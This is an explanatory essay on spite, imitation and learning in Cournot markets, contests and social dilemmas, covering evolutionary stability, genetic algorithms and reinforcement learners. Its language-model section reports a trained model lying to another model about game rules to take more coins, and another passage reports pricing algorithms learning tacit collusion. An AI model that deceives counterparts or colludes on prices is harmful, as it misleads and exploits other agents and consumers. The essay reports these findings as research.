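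The wait until all firms first produce *w* isn't especially long. Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that, for any number of firms, the expected wait grows in proportion to the average time between one firm's experiments.

They also extend the theorem beyond markets to a large class of games where each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the total of everyone's actions, and where a higher total weakens the incentive to do more. In such games, the stable strategy is the one a player would choose if it ignored its own effect on the total. Its action does change the total, though, and the change hurts the others more than it hurts the player.

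For example, suppose two herders graze *q* and *r* animals on a shared pasture, and each animal yields 12 minus the total number. The payoffs are the same as in the two-firm market, so herders who copy the more successful one end up with 6 animals each and no yield. Nobody gains from the extra animals, whereas customers in the market gain from the extra output.

Contests for a prize are another example. Suppose two players compete for $100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends $25 and gains $25 on average. If one player raises its spending to $50, it wins two times in three. Its average gain falls to $16.67, but the other's falls further, to $8.33. Under imitation, the stable level of spending is $50 each, which uses up the whole prize. Schipper's *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2004) generalises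 the theorem in a similar way and adds some forms of bargaining and price competition to the list.

### Why the effect shrinks in large populations

In Vega-Redondo's market, every firm competes with every other, so a firm that overproduces lowers the profits of all the firms that imitators compare it with. Suppose instead that firms pair off at random each round and each pair forms a separate market. All firms produce 4 except one, which produces 5. It earns 15 and its partner earns 12, but the firms in other pairs still earn 16. An imitator that copies the most profitable firm across all the markets will therefore produce 4.

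Schaffer's test also covers contests that involve only part of the population, where it compares the newcomer's expected payoff with that of a typical member of the rest. In a population of *N* firms, any other firm meets the newcomer with probability 1/(*N* − 1), so that firm's expected profit is 16 − 4/(*N* − 1). With four firms this is 14.67, which is less than the newcomer's 15, but with six firms it is 15.20 and the newcomer is behind.

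The stable output is 12/(3 − 1/(*N* − 1)), which is what two firms with a spite coefficient of 1/(*N* − 1) would produce.

| Firms in the population | Stable output when they meet in pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 4.01 |

The newcomer takes the full loss from its spite but harms only one of its *N* − 1 competitors. In an infinite population, that harm makes no difference to the comparison. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) explains that every evolutionarily stable strategy is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

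Having more firms doesn't have this effect by itself if they all stay in one market. Imitators still end up with no profit, however many there are, although selfish firms would not earn much either if there were many of them.

### The cooperation ceiling

Always copying the top earner is an extreme rule. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) study noisier versions, in which players are more likely to copy an action the more its users earn. They call a rule "purely extrinsic" if it favours neither action in itself and the chance of a switch depends only on what players earn in the current round. That chance must rise with the payoffs of those who already use the new action and never rise with anyone else's.

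Two standard models fit this description. In the Moran process, a randomly chosen player copies another player's action, and higher earners are more likely to be copied. In Fermi imitation, a player compares its earnings with those of one other player chosen at random, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy that player.

The theorem concerns games with two actions, cooperating and defecting, in which every defector always earns more than every cooperator. Players also occasionally switch at random, equally often in either direction. Under these conditions, the long-run average share of cooperators is at most one half. Players who ignored payoffs would average one half, so copying success can't produce more cooperation than that.

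To prove this, Foster and colleagues compare the real process with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same. The imaginary process treats the two actions alike, so on average half the agents cooperate. In the real process, defectors earn more, which makes each switch to defection at least as likely as in the imaginary one and each switch to cooperation at most as likely. These small biases add up provided that, when payoffs are equal, starting with more cooperators does not lead to fewer of them later. Both standard models satisfy this condition.

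The theorem still applies when cooperating is in each player's own interest. For example, suppose four players can each put 1 into a common fund or keep it. The fund multiplies the contributions by 6 and shares the result equally, so each contribution of 1 gives every player 1.5, including the contributor. A player who contributes therefore makes a net gain of 0.5, whatever the others do.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
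|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all four players contribute and one stops, that player's earnings fall from 5 to 4.5, and the others' fall from 5 to 3.5. Stopping is spiteful, but it makes that player the top earner. If the others always copy the top earner, they stop too, and everyone earns nothing. A player who then starts contributing again earns 0.5 while the others earn 1.5, so nobody copies that player.

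Players are less consistent with Fermi imitation. At the most sensitive setting that Foster and colleagues tried, a contributor who looks at a non-contributor copies it 88% of the time, and a non-contributor who looks at a contributor copies it 12% of the time. Raising the multiplier from 6 to 600 would not change these figures, because everyone receives the same share of the fund and the two players' earnings differ only by the cost of contributing.

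The two-firm market has the same structure if firms can choose only 4 or 6. A firm earns more by producing 4 whatever its rival does (16 instead of 12 if the rival produces 4, and 8 instead of 0 if the rival produces 6). But when one firm produces 6 and the other produces 4, the firm producing 6 earns 12 and its rival earns only 8. The theorem therefore implies that noisy imitators will produce 4 at most half the time.

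Foster and colleagues also calculated long-run cooperation for groups of two to eight players. They varied the players' unequal contributions, the rate of random switching, the sensitivity to payoffs, and the multiplier, which ranged from 0.5 to one and a half times the number of players. Under the Moran process and Fermi imitation, players did not cooperate more than half the time in any of the 28,000 combinations tested for each. Simulations with up to 100 players gave the same result. When players instead compared their earnings with what they would earn by switching, they cooperated more than half the time in 90% of the combinations where the multiplier was larger than the number of players.

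The calculations show that the upper bound is often loose. Fermi imitators stayed well below one half unless payoffs barely affected whom they copied. The theorem covers only games with two actions, and it doesn't apply where cooperators sometimes earn more than defectors. This can happen on networks, where cooperators who mostly meet one another may earn more than neighbouring defectors.

### Copying and envy

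An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to copy those ahead of it. Urbano Arellano and Wang (2023) prove a formal version of this idea in *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules*. Their agents follow general rules of behaviour across different kinds of situation, called contexts. After each round, an agent compares its result with that of a random peer who faced the same context and may adopt the peer's rule.

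Urbano Arellano and Wang measure envy as the expected displeasure of meeting a peer who does better in the next round. The displeasure may grow with the gap or be the same for any gap, but being ahead brings no pleasure. They prove that switching as readily as possible whenever the peer did better, and never otherwise, leads to less expected envy than any other way of copying.

Suppose that equal numbers of peers use rules that earn 1, 2 and 3, and that envy equals the size of the gap. An agent's expected envy is then 1 if its rule earns 1, one third if it earns 2, and 0 if it earns 3. When an agent switches rules, its expected envy always falls if the new rule earns more and rises if it earns less.

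The result depends on several conditions. Agents compare themselves only with peers in the same context, never switch after a tie, and look only one round ahead. Their probability of switching has an upper limit. Most importantly, each rule earns a fixed amount in each context, regardless of what other agents do.

That last condition fails in the two-firm market. If one firm produces 5 and the other 4, and the first stays at 5, the second can avoid being behind in the next round by producing anything from 5 to 7, so copying is only one of its envy-free options. Where the condition does hold, adopting a better rule takes nothing away from anyone, so there is no spite. The theorem therefore doesn't show that imitators are envious, but it does mean that an observer can't tell whether an agent minds being behind just from seeing it copy those who do better.

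### Small differences in cost

Vega-Redondo assumed that all firms have the same costs. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) shows that his result no longer holds if a single firm has even slightly lower fixed costs (costs that don't depend on output).

Suppose one of the two firms receives a bonus of 2 each round, and both produce 6. If the favoured firm tries producing 5, it earns 5 plus the bonus, or 7, while its rival earns 6. The rival doesn't know that the extra profit came from the bonus, so it also switches to 5, which leaves both firms better off.

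A smaller bonus is enough if firms can change their output in smaller steps. With steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 lets the favoured firm lead its rival step by step from 6 down to about 1. The firm can lead its rival upwards in the same way. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that for any cost advantage, if the steps are small enough, every state in which all firms produce the same output from the list will prevail some of the time in the long run.

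They then tested this on 45 students in groups of three, who played a Cournot game for 60 rounds. The outputs ranged from 20, where joint profit was highest, to the competitive level of 40, with the Cournot equilibrium at 30. The students didn't know how their earnings depended on output, but they saw everyone's choices and earnings after each round. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points a round, compared with a Cournot profit of 900. Computer simulations of imitators predicted that profits, excluding the bonus, would be more than 35% higher in these groups.

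This did not happen. Average output was 34.7 with the bonus and 34.1 without it, and profits were about 40% below the Cournot level in both cases. The most common choice was 40. The experiment had too few groups to rule out a small effect, but profits were slightly lower with the bonus instead of a third higher.

Apesteguia and colleagues consider the possibility that the students were trying to beat each other. A fixed bonus adds the same amount to a player's lead regardless of output, so it doesn't change which output gives the biggest lead. Players who wanted to come out ahead should therefore have stayed near 40, while pure imitators should have drifted away from it. The study could not establish whether this explanation was correct.

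### Copying only similar agents

Copying only similar firms keeps imitators from mistaking another firm's low costs for a good choice of output, but it doesn't remove the spite effect. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a model by Yasuhito Tanaka in which firms have different marginal costs and imitate only those with the same costs. In the long run, the price still equals marginal cost for every firm. The spite effect remains because similar firms are in the same market and earn less when one of them overproduces. To remove it, imitators would have to copy firms in other markets, as in the example with separate pairs.

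Copying within the same context can also mislead. Urbano Arellano and Wang assume that an agent copies a peer's whole rule and then applies it everywhere. When only two rules are in use, the one that does better more often takes over, however small its advantage. Suppose one rule earns 1 more than another in 60% of situations and 10 less in the other 40%. It will take over even though it earns 3.4 less on average. This harms the imitators and not a rival, so it isn't spite. But it has a similar cause, since the imitators look at who came out ahead and overlook what the choice would earn them.

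### Price competition

When firms compete by setting prices, copying the best performer can be good for the copier. In Ania's model, customers all buy from the cheapest firm, which must serve them all, and firms with the same price split the customers equally. The cost of each additional unit never falls as output rises. She proves that copying the most profitable firm's price never lowers the copier's profit, and that every evolutionarily stable price is therefore a Nash equilibrium price.

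In her example, two firms face a demand of 10 minus the price, and producing *q* units costs *q*²/2. Any shared price between 2 and about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium. Only 3.33 is evolutionarily stable, and at that price each firm earns about 5.56.

Spite still plays a part in reaching that outcome. At a price of 4, each firm earns 7.50. If one firm cuts its price to 3.50, it earns only 1.63 because it has to serve the whole market at a high cost, and the other firm sells and earns nothing. The price cut is spiteful, but copying it benefits both firms, because they split the market again and each earns 6.09.

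The same process raises profits when prices start low. At 2.50, each firm earns 2.34. If one raises its price to 3, it loses all its customers and earns nothing, but the other now has to serve everyone at 2.50 and loses 9.38. The price rise is spiteful because it hurts both firms, but the firm that made it is ahead, so the other copies it and both earn 4.38.

Ania identifies two other kinds of game in which the stable strategies and the Nash equilibrium strategies are the same. In the first, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so a player can't lose without the others gaining. In the second, a player's move always affects its own payoff more than anyone else's. A spiteful move then lowers the player's own payoff more than any rival's, so it can't put the player ahead.

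### Longer memory

The imitators in Vega-Redondo's model remember only the last round. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, points out that this makes sense for animals that live for one generation, but less so for firms, which survive and can remember earlier rounds. His firms remember at least one more round and copy the output that earned the most in any of the rounds they remember.

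In the two-firm market, this is enough for the Cournot outcome to survive single experiments. If a firm raises its output from 4 to 5, it earns 15 and its rival earns 12, but both remember that 4 earned 16, so both then produce 4. The competitive outcome also survives. A firm that cuts its output from 6 to 5 raises its own profit from 0 to 5, but its rival earns 6 by producing 6. That is the highest profit either can remember, so both then produce 6.

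Even 5 is now stable in this sense. When both firms produce 5, they earn 10 each. A firm that tries 6 earns 6, less than the 10 it remembers. A firm that tries 4 earns 12, but its rival earns 15 by staying at 5. Alós-Ferrer proves that with memory, the outputs that can prevail in the long run are exactly those from the Cournot level to the competitive level.

Imitators don't cover this range evenly, though. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2017) simulated a wider set of markets in *Cournot vs. Walras* and found that imitators spend most of their time near the competitive output. Longer memory makes the Cournot outcome more important but not the most common. Two firms experimenting in the same round can explain the pull toward higher output. If both firms produce 5 and one tries 4 while the other tries 6, total output doesn't change and the margin stays at 2, so the firm producing 6 earns 12.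 That is more than the 10 both firms remember earning, so both move to 6.

People may also stop imitating once they have seen the results. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had groups of two or three play a Cournot game for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Most earlier experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds. Players saw everyone's outputs and profits but didn't know how profits depended on outputs.

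Within 50 rounds, output reached the highly competitive levels seen in the shorter experiments. It then fell, often reaching the Cournot level after about 100 rounds, and kept falling until pairs of players earned almost as much as they could by colluding fully. Statistical models of the players' choices suggest that they stopped copying the top earner and instead matched each other's outputs, adjusting in the same direction as long as their own profits rose.

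## Agents that learn from their own payoffs, and what happens when they meet imitators

An agent can also learn by comparing what its own actions earned, without looking at anyone else. In the two-firm market, an imitator copies a rival's move from 4 to 5 because the rival earned more than the imitator did. An agent that learns from its own profits goes back to 4 after trying 5, because 4 earned it more.

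### One algorithm, two outcomes

Vriend simulated this contrast on a computer by using one learning procedure in two ways. The procedure is a *genetic algorithm*, which borrows from natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate outputs, each written as a string of zeros and ones, and makes more copies of those that earned more. It then swaps pieces between pairs of strings and occasionally flips a digit, so new outputs keep appearing.

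In the social version, the population contains one output for each firm. The firms produce, the algorithm breeds a new population from the outputs that earned the most, and each firm receives one output from it. In the individual version, each firm has its own population of outputs. It tries one output per round, and after 100 rounds the algorithm breeds a new population using only that firm's results. The social version ended up at the competitive outcome and the individual version at the Cournot outcome.

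In the two-firm market, suppose the algorithm copies outputs in proportion to their profits. When one firm produces 5 and the other 4, they earn 15 and 12, so each place in the next social population has a 56% chance of going to 5. Now suppose a firm learns individually and has tried both outputs against a rival producing 4. It earned 15 from producing 5 and 16 from producing 4, so it copies 5 only 48% of the time. Producing 5 hurts the rival just as much in both cases, but the individual learner compares only its own profits.

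### The dispute over individual learning

Jasmina Arifovic reported in 1994 that both kinds of learner reach the competitive outcome. After Vriend's study, Arifovic and Maschek repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (2006), using different versions of the algorithm and the market. They concluded that Vriend's individual learners had reached the Cournot outcome because of how he evaluated each output, combined with his cost function.

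Vallee and Yildizoglu agree that the evaluation matters, and explain how. In Arifovic's approach, a firm calculates after each round what every output in its population, including those it didn't use, would have earned at the last price. Suppose both firms produce 4 units and the profit per unit is 4. A firm then calculates that producing 5 would have earned it 20, and producing 6 would have earned it 24. It would actually have earned 15 and 12, because producing more would have lowered the price. The firm therefore keeps increasing its output until the profit per unit is zero.

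These increases are spiteful in terms of payoffs, since each one beyond 4 costs both firms money. They come from a mistake about the price, which the firm never corrects because it doesn't compare the profit it calculated with the profit it receives.

In Vriend's approach, a firm evaluates an output only by the profits it earned while using it, which already include the effect of the firm's own output on the price. Vallee and Yildizoglu tested both approaches in a market of 20 firms whose marginal costs rise with output, where the Cournot price is 82.09 and the competitive price is 74.18. With calculated profits, the price quickly fell to the competitive level in every simulation. With actual profits, it approached the Cournot level, provided firms used each population long enough before breeding a new one. Firms that bred after every round had trouble learning how their output affected the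 price. With 50 or 100 rounds per population, firms mostly learned this, although those that always played the output that looked best tended to cut production too far.

The result doesn't depend on Vriend's cost function, which answers half of Arifovic and Maschek's objection. It is less clear whether individual learners would reach the Cournot outcome if they started far from it, because the firms' first outputs all lay between 8.61 and 9.18, close to the two equilibrium outputs of 8.70 and 9.09. Riechmann (2006), in *Cournot or Walras?*, also stresses how much information agents need to learn the Cournot output.

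A later study, *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos, 2009), seems to reverse Vriend's result. It simulated markets of 4 or 20 firms, each with its own population of 20 to 50 outputs. The firms never reached the Nash equilibrium when each bred from its own population, but they played it much of the time when the algorithm pooled all the populations before breeding.

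Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reaching the equilibrium. Protopapas and colleagues accept that Vriend's individual learners bring the market's total output to the Cournot level, but also require each firm to produce its own equilibrium amount. If that amount is 4 for each of two firms, producing 3 and 5 would give the right total but wouldn't meet their requirement.

The size of the pool probably explains the rest. It held between 80 and 1,000 outputs, only a few of which were used in any one game, and the spite effect is weak when a large population plays in small groups. Schaffer's formula gives a stable output of 4.02 for random pairs in a population of 80, which is almost the Cournot output.

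Encoding outputs as strings of zeros and ones can also distort the results. In *Economic Modeling Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2009) simulated social learning among four firms, with a Cournot output of 40 per firm and a competitive output of 50. In 100 runs of a standard genetic algorithm, the firms nearly always settled at 47, 50 or 64, and at 64 each firm loses 3,584 per round.

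In binary, 64 is 1000000 and 63 is 0111111, so a firm can lower its output from 64 to 63 only by flipping all seven digits at once. Flipping one digit gives either zero or a number above 64, and a firm that switched to any of these would earn less than the others, so the firms are stuck at 64. The problem disappeared when Waltman and colleagues stored the outputs as ordinary numbers.

### Which rule people follow

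Experimenters can test whether players imitate by varying what players can see. Players who see only the price and total output can learn from their own profits, but they can't tell who earned the most. Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2023), in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, review several experiments in which players produced more when they could also see each rival's output and profit. Players would also produce more if they were copying the top earner.

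More direct tests have given less support to imitation. *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 1999) found players "rather reluctant to imitate". According to Arifovic and colleagues, making it harder for players to work out their best reply should have made copying more attractive, but it didn't raise output by much.

Envy could also explain why people produce more when they see their rivals' profits. Arifovic and colleagues built a model without imitation. Each agent keeps a set of possible output levels and favours those that would have served its objective best in the last round. Some agents are selfish, some also value the group's average profit, and "retaliatory" agents dislike earning less than the average. "Flexible" agents start out selfish, but become more retaliatory after falling behind and more cooperative after getting ahead.

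They fitted the model to an earlier experiment with three players per market. For players who saw only totals, selfish agents reproduced the clustering of output around the Cournot level. For players who saw everyone's profits, the best fit was 40% retaliatory, 40% flexible and 20% cooperative agents, with no purely selfish ones. This mixture produced both more competitive and more collusive outcomes, as in the experiment, but didn't match the exact distribution.

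In their own experiment, people played for 100 rounds in markets of two, three or four. Showing players their rivals' outputs and profits made competitive outcomes more frequent with three or four players but not with two. This is hard to explain with any simple account based on relative payoff, because in a two-player market a spiteful move harms the only rival the mover is compared with.

Learning from their own profits can also take firms below the Cournot output. Suppose each firm keeps changing its output in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls. If both firms happen to cut output from 4 to 3.5 together, each firm's profit rises from 16 to 17.5, so both continue to 3 and earn 18. A further cut to 2.5 lowers each firm's profit to 17.5, so both raise output again. The firms end up colluding without an agreement, much as Friedman and colleagues'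 players did once they stopped imitating. *Learning to Collude* also finds that a simple trial-and-error rule can lead to either the Cournot or the monopoly output, depending on how firms measure success.

### Harm that pays at once

An agent that learns from its own payoffs will sometimes harm itself and others while experimenting, but it then learns from the results to stop. If the harm continues, the agent usually benefits from it in some way.

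In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave an early example in which two agents learned a video game by trial and error. The agents collected apples, and each could fire a beam at the other. An agent that took two hits left the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost reward from the beam itself. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful.

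Suppose an agent can remove a rival for 20 steps by spending two steps shooting it. If apples are so plentiful that each agent can pick one per step, the shooter loses two apples and gains nothing, while the rival misses 20. Shooting would then be spiteful. If only one apple appears every four steps, two agents sharing get 2.5 each in 20 steps, and one agent alone gets 5. The shooter therefore gains 2.5 apples and loses only about a quarter of an apple while firing. This harm is selfish, and the agents learned to be aggressive when apples were scarce in this way.

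### Punishment that pays back later

A learning agent may also accept a loss now if it has learned that a gain follows. *Q-learning*, a common method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every step, the program moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore keep a high estimate if it tends to lead to situations with higher rewards.

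In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they had no way to communicate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

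Whether behavior counts as spite again depends on how many rounds we consider. Suppose two firms have been producing 3 each, and one switches to 4. The other could also switch to 4, and both would then earn 16 per round. Instead it produces 6 for one round, earning 12 while its rival earns 8. Both then return to 3 and earn 18 each per round.

| Rounds back at 3 each | Punisher's total gain | Rival's total gain | Verdict |
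|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 | Spite |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | Spite |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | Selfish harm |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | Mutual benefit |

All the gains are relative to both firms staying at 4. A program that has learned to value later rounds will punish its rival without giving any weight to the rival's loss. But if the rival never gives in, the program may keep punishing for a while, and it never recovers its losses. Until it learns that punishment doesn't work on this rival, its punishments are spiteful no matter how many rounds one counts.

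### Language models that learn from their own rewards

Language models might cooperate more than programs trained from scratch, because they have already learned from human writing and been trained in how to behave. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any such tendency survives reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on games against themselves, rewarding each player only for its own payoff.

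One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the familiar names removed. Every model at first earned a higher average reward than two constant defectors would, but drifted towards defection during training. The same happened in two games about dividing goods, although some Qwen models briefly did better before they too began to play greedily.

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

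The pair earns the most if the player who values the coins more takes all ten. Each player then averages 50 per round, because each has the winning hand half the time. The trained models reported their hands honestly but claimed all ten coins anyway, so each player received five. Five coins are worth 50 with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, for an average of 27.5.

A player with a losing hand gains 5 by claiming everything instead of nothing, and lowers the other player's payoff by 50. The claim is very wasteful, but it is selfish rather than spiteful because it raises the player's own payoff. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is selfish for the same reason.

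The greedy behaviour also worked against a larger model. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, running with little reasoning. The small model sometimes told its opponent that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to hold the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins. This too was selfish harm, because the lie benefited the small model at its opponent's expense.

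Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment to teach models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's usual result. Leaving out the discounting of rewards over time, the method replaces the agent's own advantage in the training signal with

own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × other's advantage,

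where β is a positive number chosen by the designer. If the agent has been doing well, training favours actions that help the other player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the other player. With β = 1 and past advantages adding up to −0.5, for example, the signal has the same form as an objective with a spite coefficient of 0.5.

However, the negative weight on the other player's reward is a means to increase the agent's own. The method assumes that the other player will more often choose actions that have served it well. The agent can therefore steer the other player towards helping it by rewarding help and punishing harm.

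In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 when they played one another. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 to the opponent's 30.0. Agents trained to maximise both players' total reward did much worse against greedy opponents, earning 17.5 to their 50.6. A new model learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the settings that worked for Qwen failed on another model, Olmo.

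In one sample game, an agent called Alice answered a greedy claim with one of her own, and went back to cooperating after the other player did. Her retaliation wasn't spiteful even in the round when it happened, because a player who claims more coins receives at least as many, whatever the other player claims. Similarly, a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting than by cooperating. By contrast, the firm that produces 6 to punish its rival has to give up profit first. The coin and prisoner's dilemma games therefore show that language models can learn to punish, but not whether they would learn to do so when punishing lowers their own payoff.

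### Imitators and optimisers in the same market

So far, learners have mostly faced their own kind. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2009) mixes two kinds of firm. Imitators copy the most successful firm of the previous round, and optimisers choose the most profitable reply to what the other firms last produced. All firms occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the imitators earn more than the optimisers.

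Suppose an imitator and an optimiser each start with an output of 4 in the two-firm market, and the imitator mistakenly raises its output to 6. The imitator then earns 12 while the optimiser earns 8. Because the imitator is ahead, it stays at 6. The optimiser cuts its output to 3, and from then on the imitator earns 18 and the optimiser earns 9. A firm with a spite coefficient of 1 and its selfish rival would earn the same profits.

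A mistake in the other direction also helps the imitator. If it slips to 3, it earns less than the optimiser and copies the optimiser's 4. Meanwhile, the optimiser responds to the 3 by moving up to 4.5, so the imitator still earns less and copies that too. By then the optimiser is moving back down, and the two settle at 4.5 for the imitator and 3.75 for the optimiser.

But once the imitator is ahead, it keeps its output the same without looking for one that might earn it more.

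| Imitator's output | Optimiser's reply | Imitator's profit | Optimiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

An imitator that has drifted up to an output of 10 earns less than it did at 4. If it cut its output to 6, both firms would earn more once the optimiser had adjusted. Staying at 10 is therefore spiteful even counting the optimiser's reaction, but the imitator's rule does not lead it to cut output.

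The imitator's high output is profitable because the optimiser responds by producing less. Two imitators producing 6 each would earn nothing, so a firm facing an imitator at 6 does better as an optimiser, earning 9, than as another imitator. Its profit is still only half the imitator's.

### Why an imitator is hard to out-earn

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper's *Unbeatable Imitation* shows that in many two-player games an opponent cannot get far ahead of an imitator, even if it knows the imitator's rule and can plan any number of rounds ahead, whereas an optimiser looks only one round ahead.

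The proof for the Cournot market is short. Each output *q* gets a score of *q*(12 − *q*), so 4 scores 32, 5 scores 35 and 6 scores 36. In any round, the difference between the two firms' profits equals the difference between their scores. Whenever the opponent earns more, the imitator copies its output and so gets the same score. To get ahead again, the opponent needs an output with a higher score, and no output scores more than 36.

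Against an imitator that starts at 4, the opponent's total lead therefore cannot exceed 36 − 32 = 4, however many rounds they play. The opponent can gain all 4 in one round by producing 6, or gain 3 by producing 5 and then 1 by producing 6. After that the imitator produces 6, and the opponent can at best tie, with neither firm making a profit.

The imitator's profit falls from 16 to 0, but so does the opponent's if it stays at an output of 6. The opponent can push the imitator's profit lower by producing more, but only by losing more than the imitator does. At an output of 8, for example, the opponent loses 16 and the imitator loses 12. If the opponent wants profit for itself, its best choice is to cut its output to 3, even though the imitator then earns twice as much as the opponent.

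The proof works because the scores put all outputs in a single order. The moves in rock-paper-scissors have no such order. When the opponent beats rock with paper, the imitator switches to paper, which the opponent can beat with scissors. The imitator then switches to scissors and loses to rock. An opponent that keeps repeating this cycle wins every round.

Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit the imitator without limit only in games that contain a cycle of this kind. Games without such a cycle include Cournot competition between two firms, contests for a prize, contributions to a common fund and every two-player game with two actions per player. In these games, the result limits only how far the imitator's payoffs can fall behind the opponent's, so the imitator may still earn very little.

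Copying can also deter an opponent from doing harm. Ueda (2025) notes in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* that imitating a more successful opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma amounts to the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. In the market, an opponent facing an imitator at 3 can earn 20 once by moving to 4. The imitator then moves to 4 and never returns to 3, so the opponent earns at most 16 per round instead of 18. A patient opponent would therefore stay at 3, even though the imitator isn't planning to punish anyone.

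People also struggle to exploit imitators. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) had people play a Cournot game against computer programs without telling them which learning rule the program followed. Many players tried to influence the program's later choices. They could exploit every type of program, including those that learned from their own payoffs or chose best replies, except the imitator. A player who produces 6 units can make a best-reply program cut its output to 3, but an imitator will produce 6 as well.

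### Copying someone in another market

The protection disappears if the imitator copies someone it doesn't compete with. Ueda studies an agent that copies a "friend" who has the same role in a separate but identical game. In his example, Alice and Bob work for the same firm. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce, and Bob decides how much orange juice. Alice knows little about her market, so she copies Bob, but she doesn't want to do worse than him.

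Ueda proves that copying guarantees this only if each action always earns the same amount, whatever the other players in the game do. The Cournot market doesn't meet this condition. Suppose Alice and Bob both produce 4, but Alice's rival produces 4 and Bob's rival produces 2. Alice earns 16 and Bob earns 24. She is behind in every round, and copying Bob doesn't help because she already produces what he does.

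Occasional exploration can help imitators in some games. In one of Ueda's examples, an agent has four actions. The first always earns 1, the fourth always earns −1, and the other two earn either amount depending on the opponent. An imitator may get stuck on the second action, earning −1 while its friend earns 1 with the same action against a different opponent. If the imitator sometimes experiments, it will eventually try the first action and earn 1. Its friend cannot earn more than that, so the imitator has no reason to switch again.

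In the Cournot market, copying a friend leads to the Cournot outcome instead of the competitive one, because Alice's overproduction hurts her rival but not Bob, the friend she compares herself with. An imitator that copies its rival is both spiteful and hard to beat because it harms the firm it copies.

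## How learned choice of partners lets spite spread

A firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 earns more than the rival it harms, but less than firms in other markets where nobody does this. When firms in a large population meet in pairs, spite can therefore spread only if it mainly harms firms that aren't spiteful.

Suppose half the firms always produce 4 and the other half always produce 5, and each pair of firms forms its own market. A firm's profit then depends on its partner:

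| | Partner produces 4 | Partner produces 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm produces 4** | 16 | 12 |
| **Firm produces 5** | 15 | 10 |

A firm producing 5 would earn more by producing 4, whichever type of partner it had. If firms meet at random, those producing 4 earn 14 on average and those producing 5 earn 12.5. But if 80% of meetings are between unlike firms, those producing 4 average 12.8 and those producing 5 average 14. Firms that copy the higher-earning type will then switch to 5. The firms producing 5 are ahead because other firms seldom harm them in the same way, not because they profit from the harm they do.

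This pattern, in which agents meet their own type less often than chance would have it, is *negative assortment*.

### Hamilton's rule

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour when

−*C* + *RB* > 0,

where *C* is the fitness the actor loses, *B* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *R* is their relatedness. A spiteful act has a positive *C* and a negative *B*, so selection can favour it only if *R* is negative too.

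Relatedness can be negative because it is a comparison. Patel and colleagues compare the actor's victims with the bystanders it leaves unharmed:

*R* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) / (1 − *Q*₂),

where *Q*₁ is the chance that a victim shares the actor's gene and *Q*₂ is the chance that a bystander does. If these chances are 20% and 50%, *R* is −0.6. An act that costs the actor 1 and the victim 4 then scores −1 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.4, so selection favours it. With the same losses, any *R* below −0.25 would be enough.

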